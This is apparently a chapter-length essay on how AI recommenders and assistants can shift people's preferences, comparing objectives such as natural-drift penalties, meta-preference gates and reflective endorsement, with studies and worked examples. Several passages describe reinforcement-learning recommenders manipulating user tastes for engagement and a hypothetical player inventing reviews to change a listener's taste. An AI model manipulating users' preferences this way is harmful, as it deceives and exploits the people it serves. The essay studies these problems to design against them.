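Carroll and colleagues define natural drift as a probability distribution over the series of cognitive states the person would pass through if the agent did nothing throughout. A policy influences the person if it makes any series more or less likely than inaction would. As before, let xₜ be what happens at step t and θₜ the person's state as that step begins. Let θ̃ₜ be the state the person would have been in if the agent had done nothing.

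A designer can let the naturally drifted person do the scoring. The agent then maximises the expected value of

R(x₁; θ̃₁) + R(x₂; θ̃₂) + … + R(xₘ; θ̃ₘ).

θ̃ₜ is uncertain, so each term averages over the states the person might naturally have reached, weighted by probability. This is the counterfactual evaluator again, with inaction as the default policy.

Alternatively, the real person can keep the score while the agent pays a penalty for moving her off her natural course. This requires some measure of how far she has moved. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use

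D = E[R(x₁; θ₁) − R(x₁; θ̃₁)] + … + E[R(xₘ; θₘ) − R(xₘ; θ̃ₘ)],

which is how much more the real person likes what she gets than her natural self would have liked it. They call D a distance, but it behaves oddly for one. It is zero whenever the two selves agree about the things the agent actually provides, however much they disagree about everything else. If Mira learned to love jazz and the player went on playing pop, D would register no change. It can also be negative, when the natural self would have liked the results more than the real person does. Subtracting λ times D from the real person's score leaves, at each step,

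(1 − λ)R(xₜ; θₜ) + λR(xₜ; θ̃ₜ),

so the penalty amounts to dividing the vote between the real person and her natural self.

The strictest version forbids influence altogether. The agent maximises the real-time objective, R(x₁; θ₁) + … + R(xₘ; θₘ), but may use only policies under which every series of states is exactly as likely as it would be under inaction. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in 2024, reasoning that real-time reward looks plausible once influence is ruled out. Under this rule, Mira's player could not give her the lessons.

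### A simulated recommender

The 2022 work tested the penalty on a simulated recommender system. In the simulation, a taste is a direction, measured in degrees, and a user scores an item by how well it matches that direction. Users tend to choose items they score highly. Their tastes also change, following a rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences. At each step, users shift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to those they already have. All users start near 130 degrees. They choose more predictably when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement if it can move them there. The researchers deliberately built in this incentive to manipulate users.

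A real recommender cannot observe tastes, only what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on such records to estimate each user's current taste and use that estimate to predict the user's next choice. They assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices, though the network still did well when this assumption was somewhat wrong. They had 10,000 records of ten steps each, gathered under a mixture of recommenders, and held back a quarter of them for testing. By repeatedly feeding the network its own predicted choices, they could estimate how tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody had deployed.

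Ideally, "natural" drift would be how a user's tastes would change if she knew about all the available content and could attend to all of it. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers instead used the drift expected under a recommender that shows items at random. They then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty. The penalised objective scores recommendations by the user's actual tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have had under random recommendations, and gives the three scores equal weight. For comparison, they also trained recommenders that consider only the next step.

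| Tastes that do the scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning pushed users' tastes into one small region. This earned the most engagement, but the same users would have scored the items they chose at −1.09 by their natural tastes. The penalty raised this score to 4.57 and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

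The total improved as expected, since the penalised recommender was trained to raise it. The method faces a harder test when the designer has only the learned model of users and not the simulated users themselves. Recommenders trained inside the model did almost as well, with a natural score of 4.43 under the penalty. However, the model overestimated the natural score of the recommender that had no penalty, putting it at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a designer who looked only at the estimate for the manipulative one would have been wrongly reassured.

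The objective would not serve Mira well. She would never have had the lessons without the player, so her initial and natural selves both score pop at 1 and jazz at 0. After the lessons, an evening of jazz earns 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and an evening of pop earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the player sticks to pop. If her initial and natural selves also score jingles at 0, then after the jingle campaign an evening of jingles earns 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, level with pop. The objective therefore scores jingles, a taste she would have refused, above jazz, the taste she asked for, only because the campaign left her with a stronger taste.

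### Derek and the clickbait reader

In their 2024 comparison, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent scored by a person's natural preferences may still do that person serious harm. Without his assistant, Derek would never take up poetry, so his natural self would keep longing to be a poet. If the assistant is scored by that self's preferences, it behaves just as it did under initial reward. The preferences Derek has as an unhappy poet are not part of his natural drift, so they don't count.

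The other example is a news feed that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait appeals to readers at first but disillusions them with the feed. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader who still trusts the feed scores news at 2 and clickbait at 3, while a disillusioned reader scores clickbait at −5. Under the default, which is to show only news, the reader would never become disillusioned. Her natural self therefore always prefers clickbait, and the feed keeps serving it even after the real reader has come to despise it. A feed that optimizes plain real-time reward does better because it counts her disillusionment. It shows news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later steps for her disillusionment to affect.

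The penalty can make things worse. D is negative here, because the natural reader would have enjoyed the clickbait more than the real one does, so the penalty raises clickbait's score. In the long run, clickbait scores (1 − λ)(−5) + 3λ = 8λ − 5 a step, against 2 for news, so the feed switches from news to clickbait once λ exceeds 7/8.

The strict constraint protects both Derek and the reader. But it picks the default action in all five of the small examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, so it also leaves Diana on the couch. It would be even more restrictive in practice, because any choice of content influences people a little, and a feed that had to leave every probability exactly as it was could do almost nothing. Allowing some tolerance would bring back the question of how to measure the distance.

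### Harm as a by-product

Neither Derek's assistant nor the news feed gains anything from the change it causes. Each does harm by giving the natural self what it wants. Removing a control incentive cannot prevent this, so Farquhar and colleagues say that their path-specific objective also needs the protected variable to be stable. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and could even be used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can take only a single bad outcome.

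Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation where neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever types of article they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours recommenders that make users' tastes easier to predict. They removed this incentive by scoring the recommenders against an estimate of users' natural preferences. They tried three ways of estimating these preferences, which were holding them at their starting point, letting each user's interest in their favourite topic grow slightly at every step, and simulating a random recommender. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without making recommendations noticeably less accurate.

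Users' tastes still drifted, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics. An older remedy, which moves the recommenders to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by improving accuracy. Even entirely random recommendations changed users' tastes.

That last result is a problem for the 2022 simulation, which used random recommendations to represent natural drift. If people come to like what they see, a random feed will make them like whatever its catalogue contains most of. If three-fifths of the catalogue were football, users' "natural" drift would be towards football, and an agent penalised for departing from that drift would treat the effects of an editor's purchasing decisions as the users' own development. Farquhar and colleagues assumed in their simulation that exposure increases interest, so their result shows that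 random recommendations are not a neutral baseline if real people respond this way, but not that people do.

### Estimating drift in real people

People's preferences change noticeably within weeks. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and surveyed them seven times about 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk. Participants also named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and six preferences it might affect. In 17.5 per cent of the 470 cases with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. To predict such changes, a model would have to foresee both what happens to a person and how she reacts, and an assistant that helps someone find a new job has already affected both.

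Predicting the reaction is also difficult. Li and colleagues gave 25 AI models long conversation histories in which simulated users mentioned life events without saying how their preferences had changed. All the models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 per cent on the whole test, where guessing would score 20 per cent. Newer models have since overtaken it. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

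Platforms have far more data, but their users are already influenced by recommenders. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on a million records of real engagement and finds that in 77 per cent of 1,554 sustained histories, users kept returning to the same category of content. These records do not show whether users returned because they liked the content or because the platform kept offering it. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes how the recommender in use shapes what people do, what becomes popular and what creators make, and all of this enters the training data for later models. Even when a platform tries a new recommender on a small group, the old one still affects what that group sees and does. The 2022 researchers hoped that data from many different recommenders would help a model generalise. Such data may help the model tell recommenders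 apart, but it still comes from users whom recommenders have influenced.

A designer who measures natural drift by switching the system off can end up counting the system's earlier influence as part of the users' own development. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Part of the explanation seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

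If the shift in the experiment was a by-product of ranking posts for engagement, then some political opinions are less stable than Farquhar and colleagues supposed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other side did not change detectably, so their assumption that political beliefs are stable may hold for only some attitudes.

A controlled experiment can do better when the influence is brief. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings and four with a neutral one. On a nine-point scale, the ratings that the persuasive chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings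 of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed at about 5.4, which gives a rough estimate of drift without persuasion. (The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is where extreme ratings tend to go anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out.)

How much an AI appears to change people's preferences can depend on the comparison used. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Before the conversation, 69.6 per cent of participants in one experiment and 63.2 per cent in the other chose the AI. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, against 45.5 per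 cent of those who had talked to a human. Relative to the initial choices, the AI seems to have changed the overall split very little and the human strangers seem to have changed it a lot, although comparing only the two groups' later choices would suggest a large effect of the AI. In a further study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans when the conversations were personal. Everyone in that study used the AI, so there is no estimate of how their preferences would have changed without it.

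This is partly a problem of measurement, but someone also has to decide what "without the agent" means, because a feed must show something. Carroll and colleagues chose news as the default in the clickbait example because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show news, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The default could also be a chronological feed, a rival company's recommender or no app at all, and each might lead the same person to different tastes. They reply that inaction is still a useful idealisation in theory, and that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Caution is good advice, but an objective that depends on natural drift cannot be computed until someone picks a default.

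### Whether drift deserves its authority

Even a perfect prediction of natural drift would not explain why an agent should follow it. Without any agent's influence, people become lonely, take up gambling and fall for conspiracy theories. An agent scored by natural preferences will serve the resulting tastes too, as long as it did not cause them. The 2022 researchers say only that they somewhat trust natural drift, not that it is good. They think a recommender that takes people far from it deserves a closer look, and they offer the penalty as a hedge for when nobody can say which changes are desirable. This is a reasonable defence of using natural drift as a way to flag recommenders for review. It is less convincing as a defence of using it in an objective, which has to rank a person's natural course against a better one.

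Teaching and therapy are the obvious problem cases, because people use them to change in ways they would not have changed alone. The 2022 framework could accommodate them, since natural drift is only one of its "safe shifts" and designers can add others. They could add changes that follow from lessons a user has asked for, so that Mira's love of jazz would count. But it would count because she asked for the lessons, so the proposal would no longer work without input from users.

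A penalty based on natural drift can also be too lenient. Suppose a friend would have taught Mira to love jazz this month, but the player changes her taste first by inventing reviews that say clever people listen to it. Her taste changes just as it would have anyway, so the penalty is zero. A cognitive state also includes beliefs, so trusting invented reviews puts Mira in a different state from learning from a friend, but the penalty can reflect this only if the designer's model records the belief. A model that infers her state only from which items were on offer and which she chose, as the one in the simulation did, infers the same state in both cases. If Mira finds out about the reviews, she may well consider herself harmed even though she would have come to love jazz anyway, since she can be glad of the taste and still object to how she got it.

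## Counting changes that meta-preferences approve

Mira is glad she has a taste for jazz, and she resents the invented reviews. These are opinions about her own preferences, and no objective described so far directly elicits such opinions. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a satisfactory objective must do so. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to like jazz or wishing one didn't enjoy gossip.

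Ashton and Franklin criticise three remedies that deal with how a change comes about: the counterfactual evaluator, the penalty for departing from natural drift, and the path-specific objective. They like the idea behind the penalty, which at least targets the wrong kind of change, but they think random recommendations are a poor standard for the right kind. Their general complaint is that some users welcome the changes that content causes in them, so "causal analysis alone won't cut it". Two people may come to like the same thing through the same videos, and one may be pleased while the other is appalled. A rule based only on causes must treat the two alike.

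They add that learning meta-preferences is the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If "welcome" means welcome to the person, this is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether every welcome change is good. A designer still needs causal analysis to see whether the agent can gain by influencing the person's approval.

### Liking, wanting to like, and how one gets there

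Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Ashton and Franklin also describe the reverse, a person who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves. In both cases the meta-preference is about a preference the person has now, and the person may have no wish to change it. For example, a man may be embarrassed by his love of reality television and still hope to be watching it in twenty years.

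Other meta-preferences are about preferences a person does not yet have. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. A recommender can fail such a person by changing their tastes against their wishes, but also by never helping them make the change they want. If it learns only from past orders, it will always suggest meals without mushrooms.

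People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a preference-change preference. They argue that a change can be wrong because of how it happens, even if the person wants the resulting preference. The mushroom-hater might gladly take cooking lessons to learn to like mushrooms, but object to a drug slipped into the soup.

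Franklin and colleagues separate permissible change from manipulation using an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot understand. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while induced addiction is not. Drawing also on advice from behavioural science, they conclude that people have strong reason to prefer means of change that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their goals. This conclusion is about what people would be wise to prefer rather than what they do prefer. A smoker who pays a hypnotist has chosen a method that bypasses reflection, and a test that respects preferences about means should presumably let the result count.

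Secret influence is a problem for any such test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people cannot consent to influence they don't know about. Ashton and Franklin think that people can also be manipulated openly, even when they know exactly how the manipulation works. Either way, Mira's opinion of the reviews counts for little until she learns that someone invented them.

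### Frankfurt's addict and Watson's objection

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous the distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks, he is a bystander to his own behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the idea to social media and adds the example of a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather paint.

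Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. Calling the addict's wish "higher" describes what it is about but gives no reason why it should override his other desires. If its authority depends on whether the addict endorses it, the same question arises about that endorsement, and so on without end. Watson argued that authority comes instead from people's values, meaning their judgements about what is worth doing, which are mostly not about desires.

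Frankfurt answered in the 1980s that stopping the series need not be arbitrary. Someone checking a sum may stop because they are confident that further checks would give the same result. A person can likewise commit decisively to a desire, believing that more reflection would reveal no conflict. He later described this in terms of satisfaction, meaning that the person has no restless wish to change their condition.

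This deals with the regress, but an endorsement test needs more. Once the feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he may be wholehearted about it. His satisfaction cannot show whether he came to his beliefs in a way he would once have accepted, so the test must also cover how the change came about. Apart from that, a designer can avoid some of the dispute. Mira's wish to like jazz need not express her true self to be useful, as long as it gives the player information that her scores for pop and jazz leave out.

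### Scoring a change of evaluator

In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can express a view about influence only by scoring the agent's actions. The researchers suggest letting reward functions also score transitions from one reward function to another.

A person in cognitive state θ* gives the score V(θ → θ′, a; θ*) to moving from state θ to state θ′ by means a. A designer could simply add these scores to the real-time reward. Bob's disapproval would then count against showing him theories, but enough later enjoyment could outweigh it. The longer the interaction, the stronger his disapproval would have to be to protect him.

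Alternatively, V can work as a gate. Let σₜ be the evaluator that scores step t, beginning with the person as she is, so σ₁ = θ₁. After each step,

σₜ₊₁ = θₜ₊₁ if V(σₜ → θₜ₊₁, a; σₜ) > 0, and otherwise σₜ₊₁ = σₜ.

The agent then maximises

R(x₁; σ₁) + … + R(xₘ; σₘ).

The last evaluator to pass the test decides whether the next one may take over. Suppose Mira approves of coming to love jazz through lessons. The player then expects 20 points from the lessons and ten evenings of jazz, against 12 for playing pop throughout, so it teaches her. She disapproves of the jingle campaign, so an evening of jingles still scores 0 after it. After the campaign, the player could earn at most 10 points, by returning to pop for ten evenings, so it does not run the campaign. If she came to like jingles by accident, it would keep playing pop.

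None of the earlier objectives could produce this result. Mira still scores jazz at 0 when she judges the lessons, but the player now relies on whether she approves of the change in her preferences.

### Questions for Mira, Bob and Diana

The gate needs an answer about the new preference and an answer about the means. For the three running examples, the questions might be these:

| Person | About the preference | About the means |
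|---|---|---|
| Mira | Would you like to become someone who enjoys jazz? And jingles? | Would you be happy to get there through lessons? Through jingles slipped between your songs? |
| Bob | Would you want to believe these theories? | Would you accept a feed bringing you round to them by repetition? |
| Diana | Would you like to want exercise even on evenings when you are tired? | May the trainer nudge you off the couch, even if you object at the time? |

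Bob and Diana had identical scores, but their answers here could differ. Diana can lie on the couch with no wish to move and still say she would like to be someone who wanted to. She might also say yes to the first question and no to the second, because she wants to exercise more but can't bear an app that nags.

The timing of the question still matters. If Diana says no when tired and yes when energised, the designer must again choose between her selves. The problem is worse for Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asks. He will probably say he is glad to have seen the truth, and the gate will then block any change that would take him back. Asking about means might help, for instance whether he would still trust the theories if he learned that a feed had picked them to keep him watching.

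### Finding out what people want to want

Behaviour is a poor guide to people's preferences and meta-preferences. Brown describes someone who scrolls past one video and pauses on another for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed the second video, hated it, thought it a waste of time, or paused because their spouse was talking. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds will recommend similar videos in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design.

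Some behaviour is more informative, though, including behaviour that Brown cites. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People who set such limits are making a choice about their later choices. A platform could look for the same conflict by asking people how many hours they want to spend on it next month and comparing their answers with the hours they actually spend.

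Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before it shows anything likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. This would be harder than rating films, because a rating describes what is in the film, whereas the recommender would have to predict how the film will affect a particular viewer. Consent also suits a course of lessons better than a feed. Mira can agree to learn jazz, but no single song in a feed would change her preferences much, and she would soon tire of approving each one.

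They also suggest showing people the preferences that the system has inferred. If it has inferred from someone's viewing that she likes 1970s musicals, she can say whether that is right, and if she says no, the system treats the viewing as an anomaly. But her "no" could mean either that the inference is wrong or that it is right and she would rather not like these musicals. Only the second meaning expresses a meta-preference, so the system would need to ask which she meant.

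People can partly predict their future reactions. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a person's own guess about a particular film predicts their later rating better than all of a recommender's signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cuts the forecasting error by a quarter. But the most confident people were somewhat too optimistic, and users of the film site MovieLens ignored most requests for a guess. Mira's task is also harder, because she has to judge jazz by a taste she doesn't have yet.

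Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender that aimed at the preferences people would like to have. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained models to predict both answers from reactions to other articles. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The recommender chose it by their predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences or at random. For 2,504 people the actual and ideal choices differed, and the results for them were as follows (all but the first row on a seven-point scale):

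| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the ideal recommender's article less but valued it more. This may be partly because they wanted to give the respectable answer, since the ideal recommender favoured personal finance tips while the other favoured a paternity scandal. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. Reading one article can't show whether such a recommender would bring people's tastes closer to their ideals, or whether they would be glad if it did.

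More recent work looks for alternatives to rating single items, which is tiresome and hard to generalise from. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who engaged with news they did not endorse. Each built a feed for an invented person, guided by values such as accuracy and diversity. Participants found these feeds more reliable and more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. Because they were choosing for someone else, they did not need to make themselves look good. But they were also describing what would suit that person, who may not share their weaknesses.

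People often cannot say what they want without help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which features made a post better or worse. The others received similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. Among those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description and 23 per cent had no preference. The other group split almost evenly.

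An interview may also create some of the preferences it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran treat every attempt to measure preferences as an intervention in them, and note that people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when a description gives survival rates instead of death rates. In Brown's example, the unhappy lawyer discovers her wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. That seems a good way to arrive at a meta-preference, but someone who would profit from her taking up painting could have asked the same question.

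### Conflicts, gaps and bad ideals

Mira may want to love jazz and also want no app to influence her tastes. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that people settle conflicts between preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and on how someone presents the issue. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is sensible, but the gate does not depend on how strong either preference is. A designer can account for strength by adding V to the reward, but then needs a common scale for how much Mira likes pop and how much she minds liking it.

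People often have no meta-preference about a change in their tastes. If the gate requires explicit approval, a new taste that Mira has never thought about cannot count, and the player will keep following her old one. If the gate admits everything she hasn't refused, the sponsor only has to find a taste she never thought to refuse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns against letting a system fill such gaps with its own ranking, because it might then steer people who haven't yet formed a preference into whichever careers it ranked highest. The paper proposes that the system treat some options as incomparable. That would stop the player from pushing Mira towards jazz or opera when she has no view, although the player would still have to choose something to play.

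Franklin and colleagues mention people who disown their own sexist or racist instincts, and for them the meta-preference is clearly the better guide. But other meta-preferences are objectionable or harmful. A person with an eating disorder may wish not to want food, and someone brought up to be ashamed of same-sex attraction may wish not to feel it. Brown describes Hao, a bisexual man whose recommendations lead him to explore a side of himself that had become less prominent. If shame had made Hao disapprove of that change beforehand, the gate would have excluded it. A designer who wanted to count the change anyway would need some basis other than Hao's meta-preferences at the time.

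Platforms may not want to know their users' ideals, because serving them could reduce engagement, which is how companies funded by advertising earn money. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, fewer people chose the recommended article when the recommendations served their ideals. Participants said they would pay about a fifth more for the service, but people who say this in a survey may not actually pay. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that governments encourage companies to disclose what their algorithms optimise and to give users more control over it.

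### Whether meta-preferences are more stable

Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences change less than preferences. They say a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now but not that person's wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. They cite Pettigrew for the claim and give no measurements.

Their example compares a very specific preference with a very general meta-preference. The wish to be healthy will probably outlast lunch, but so will a general fondness for salty food. General wishes also give the player little guidance. Mira may have wanted to be a cultivated person all her life, but the player can't tell from that whether to teach her jazz. A wish to like mushrooms is specific enough to act on, but one bad meal might end it. The chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues also gives some evidence that more reflective attitudes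 can shift quickly. Its moral ratings are not meta-preferences, but people often disown a desire because they think it wrong.

The test could work even if meta-preferences are not fully stable. Carroll and colleagues describe a theory by the economist David George, who uses second-order preferences to judge changes of taste. George argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that one can still judge a person's welfare when both kinds change, provided they don't change in tandem. That condition fails when the theories that convert Bob also persuade him that only fools believe the news.

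An agent that needs meta-preferences to approve a preference change has a reason to change both together. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could target a user's meta-preferences to get approval for other preference changes. They expect manipulation to be harder, though perhaps not impossible, for a recommender that obeys meta-preferences, and they leave open how hard it would be.

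## Counting changes the person would endorse on reflection

Mira may want to like jazz only because she has read reviews saying that clever people listen to it. If she learned that the player had invented those reviews, she might stop wanting to like it. A player that relied on her meta-preference would then be relying on her mistake. A designer could instead count only the changes that have Mira's reflective endorsement, meaning those she would approve if she knew the facts and had time to think without pressure.

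Reflective endorsement is hypothetical, because Mira may never actually reflect. It can conflict both with the approval her actual selves give at particular moments and with the meta-preferences she already has. After the jingle campaign, she may say she is glad of it, and she may always have wished for simpler tastes, yet she might condemn the campaign if she found out that a sponsor had paid for it. Shame could have made Hao disapprove of what his recommendations led him to explore, but he might approve after thinking about where the shame came from.

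### Who reflects, on what and for how long

The gate that relies on meta-preferences needs only a small change. Suppose that a person who starts in state σ and goes through a certain procedure of reflection would end up in state ρ(σ). The changed evaluator then takes over only if

V(σₜ → θₜ₊₁, a; ρ(σₜ)) > 0.

As before, V is the score for changing from one cognitive state to another by means a, but it is now the score Mira would give after reflection instead of the one she gives as she is.

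The designer has to decide which self starts reflecting, whether that self judges the new preference or the process that produced it, what information it gets and how long it thinks. For Bob, the information matters most. If Bob the conspiracy theorist reflects using only what he already believes, he will approve of the feed. With good evidence about the theories, he would probably reject them, and natural Bob would too. This means that when a change depends on false beliefs, the choice of self may not matter much. Tests that consult actual selves lack this advantage. Even while lying on the couch, Diana might approve of the nudges if she remembered how she felt after her last few workouts.

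Endorsement on reflection is harder to judge for tastes, because no fact about jingles shows that Mira is wrong to enjoy them. Reflection can only change her view of how she came to enjoy them or of what they displace. Choosing how long she should reflect is also hard. With five minutes she may not get past her first reaction, and after twenty years she may have become someone whose opinion the present Mira has no reason to accept.

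### Ideal observers and informed selves

Philosophers have long used hypothetical judges of this kind to explain what makes things right or good. Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, and is impartial and calm but otherwise a normal person. Such an observer could overrule Hao's shame. But it would probably have no opinion on whether Mira should prefer jazz to pop, and any opinion it did have would not be Mira's own.

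Full-information accounts keep the person as her own judge. They hold that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew what her options would really be like (Sobel, 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). Sobel's examples include a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after trying it.

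Supporters disagree about the details. Richard Brandt required knowledge only of established facts. Peter Railton required full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, and asked what this informed self would want the actual person to want. Railton's wording avoids relying on the informed self's own tastes, which the extra information might have changed. A Mira who knew every record ever made might be bored by all of them, but she could still recommend jazz to the real Mira.

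The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who think desires make things good have any reason to prefer informed desires. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If nothing is good independently of what Mira wants, there seems to be nothing for her better-informed desires to get right. Sobel replies that the information is there to give her an accurate idea of the options. Someone comparing ice cream flavours can usefully clean their palate between tastings without knowing which flavour ought to win. Sobel is writing about well-being, but his reply also suggests that designers should add only information that helps Mira understand the lessons. A designer who keeps adjusting the procedure until she gives a sensible answer is using their own judgement.

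Norlin's (1995) review summarises two objections by Connie Rosati to the idea of a fully informed adviser. First, the adviser may care about things that the person doesn't. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to empathise with them, but the woman herself may lack that ability and so not care what the adviser recommends. Second, some lives can be appreciated only by a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness might have no settled character on which to base a preference between them.

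Norlin thinks the second argument shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that both arguments apply to the requirement that the adviser know everything, and that Rosati might accept an account requiring only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. The weaker requirement also suits an endorsement test better, because it keeps the judge similar enough to Mira that she might recognise the verdict as her own.

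### Extrapolated volition

The best-known version in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B Fred's volition, meaning what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

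The third condition takes meta-preferences into account without treating them as final. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of his hatred one day. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

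He also describes three ways a volition can be hard to use. Spread means that it is unpredictable, as when Mira could come to love either jazz or opera. Muddle means that it conflicts with itself, as when Derek longs to be a poet when he isn't one and hates it when he is. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the volition incomprehensible.

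Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not extrapolate far beyond the friend's current wishes. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. An AI could look further ahead, but it should trust a prediction that people's distant future selves would object to something more than a prediction that they would approve. If there were an 80 per cent chance that those future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. When people's future wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

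In Mira's case, this caution would mean counting a new taste only if she would readily endorse it once someone explained how it came about. That would exclude the jingles. It might also exclude tastes she could defend only after years of listening, and the player would then keep choosing music to suit her old ones. Refusing to count a change is cautious only if the old preferences are a safe guide.

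### Daniel, Elsa and the way a change happens

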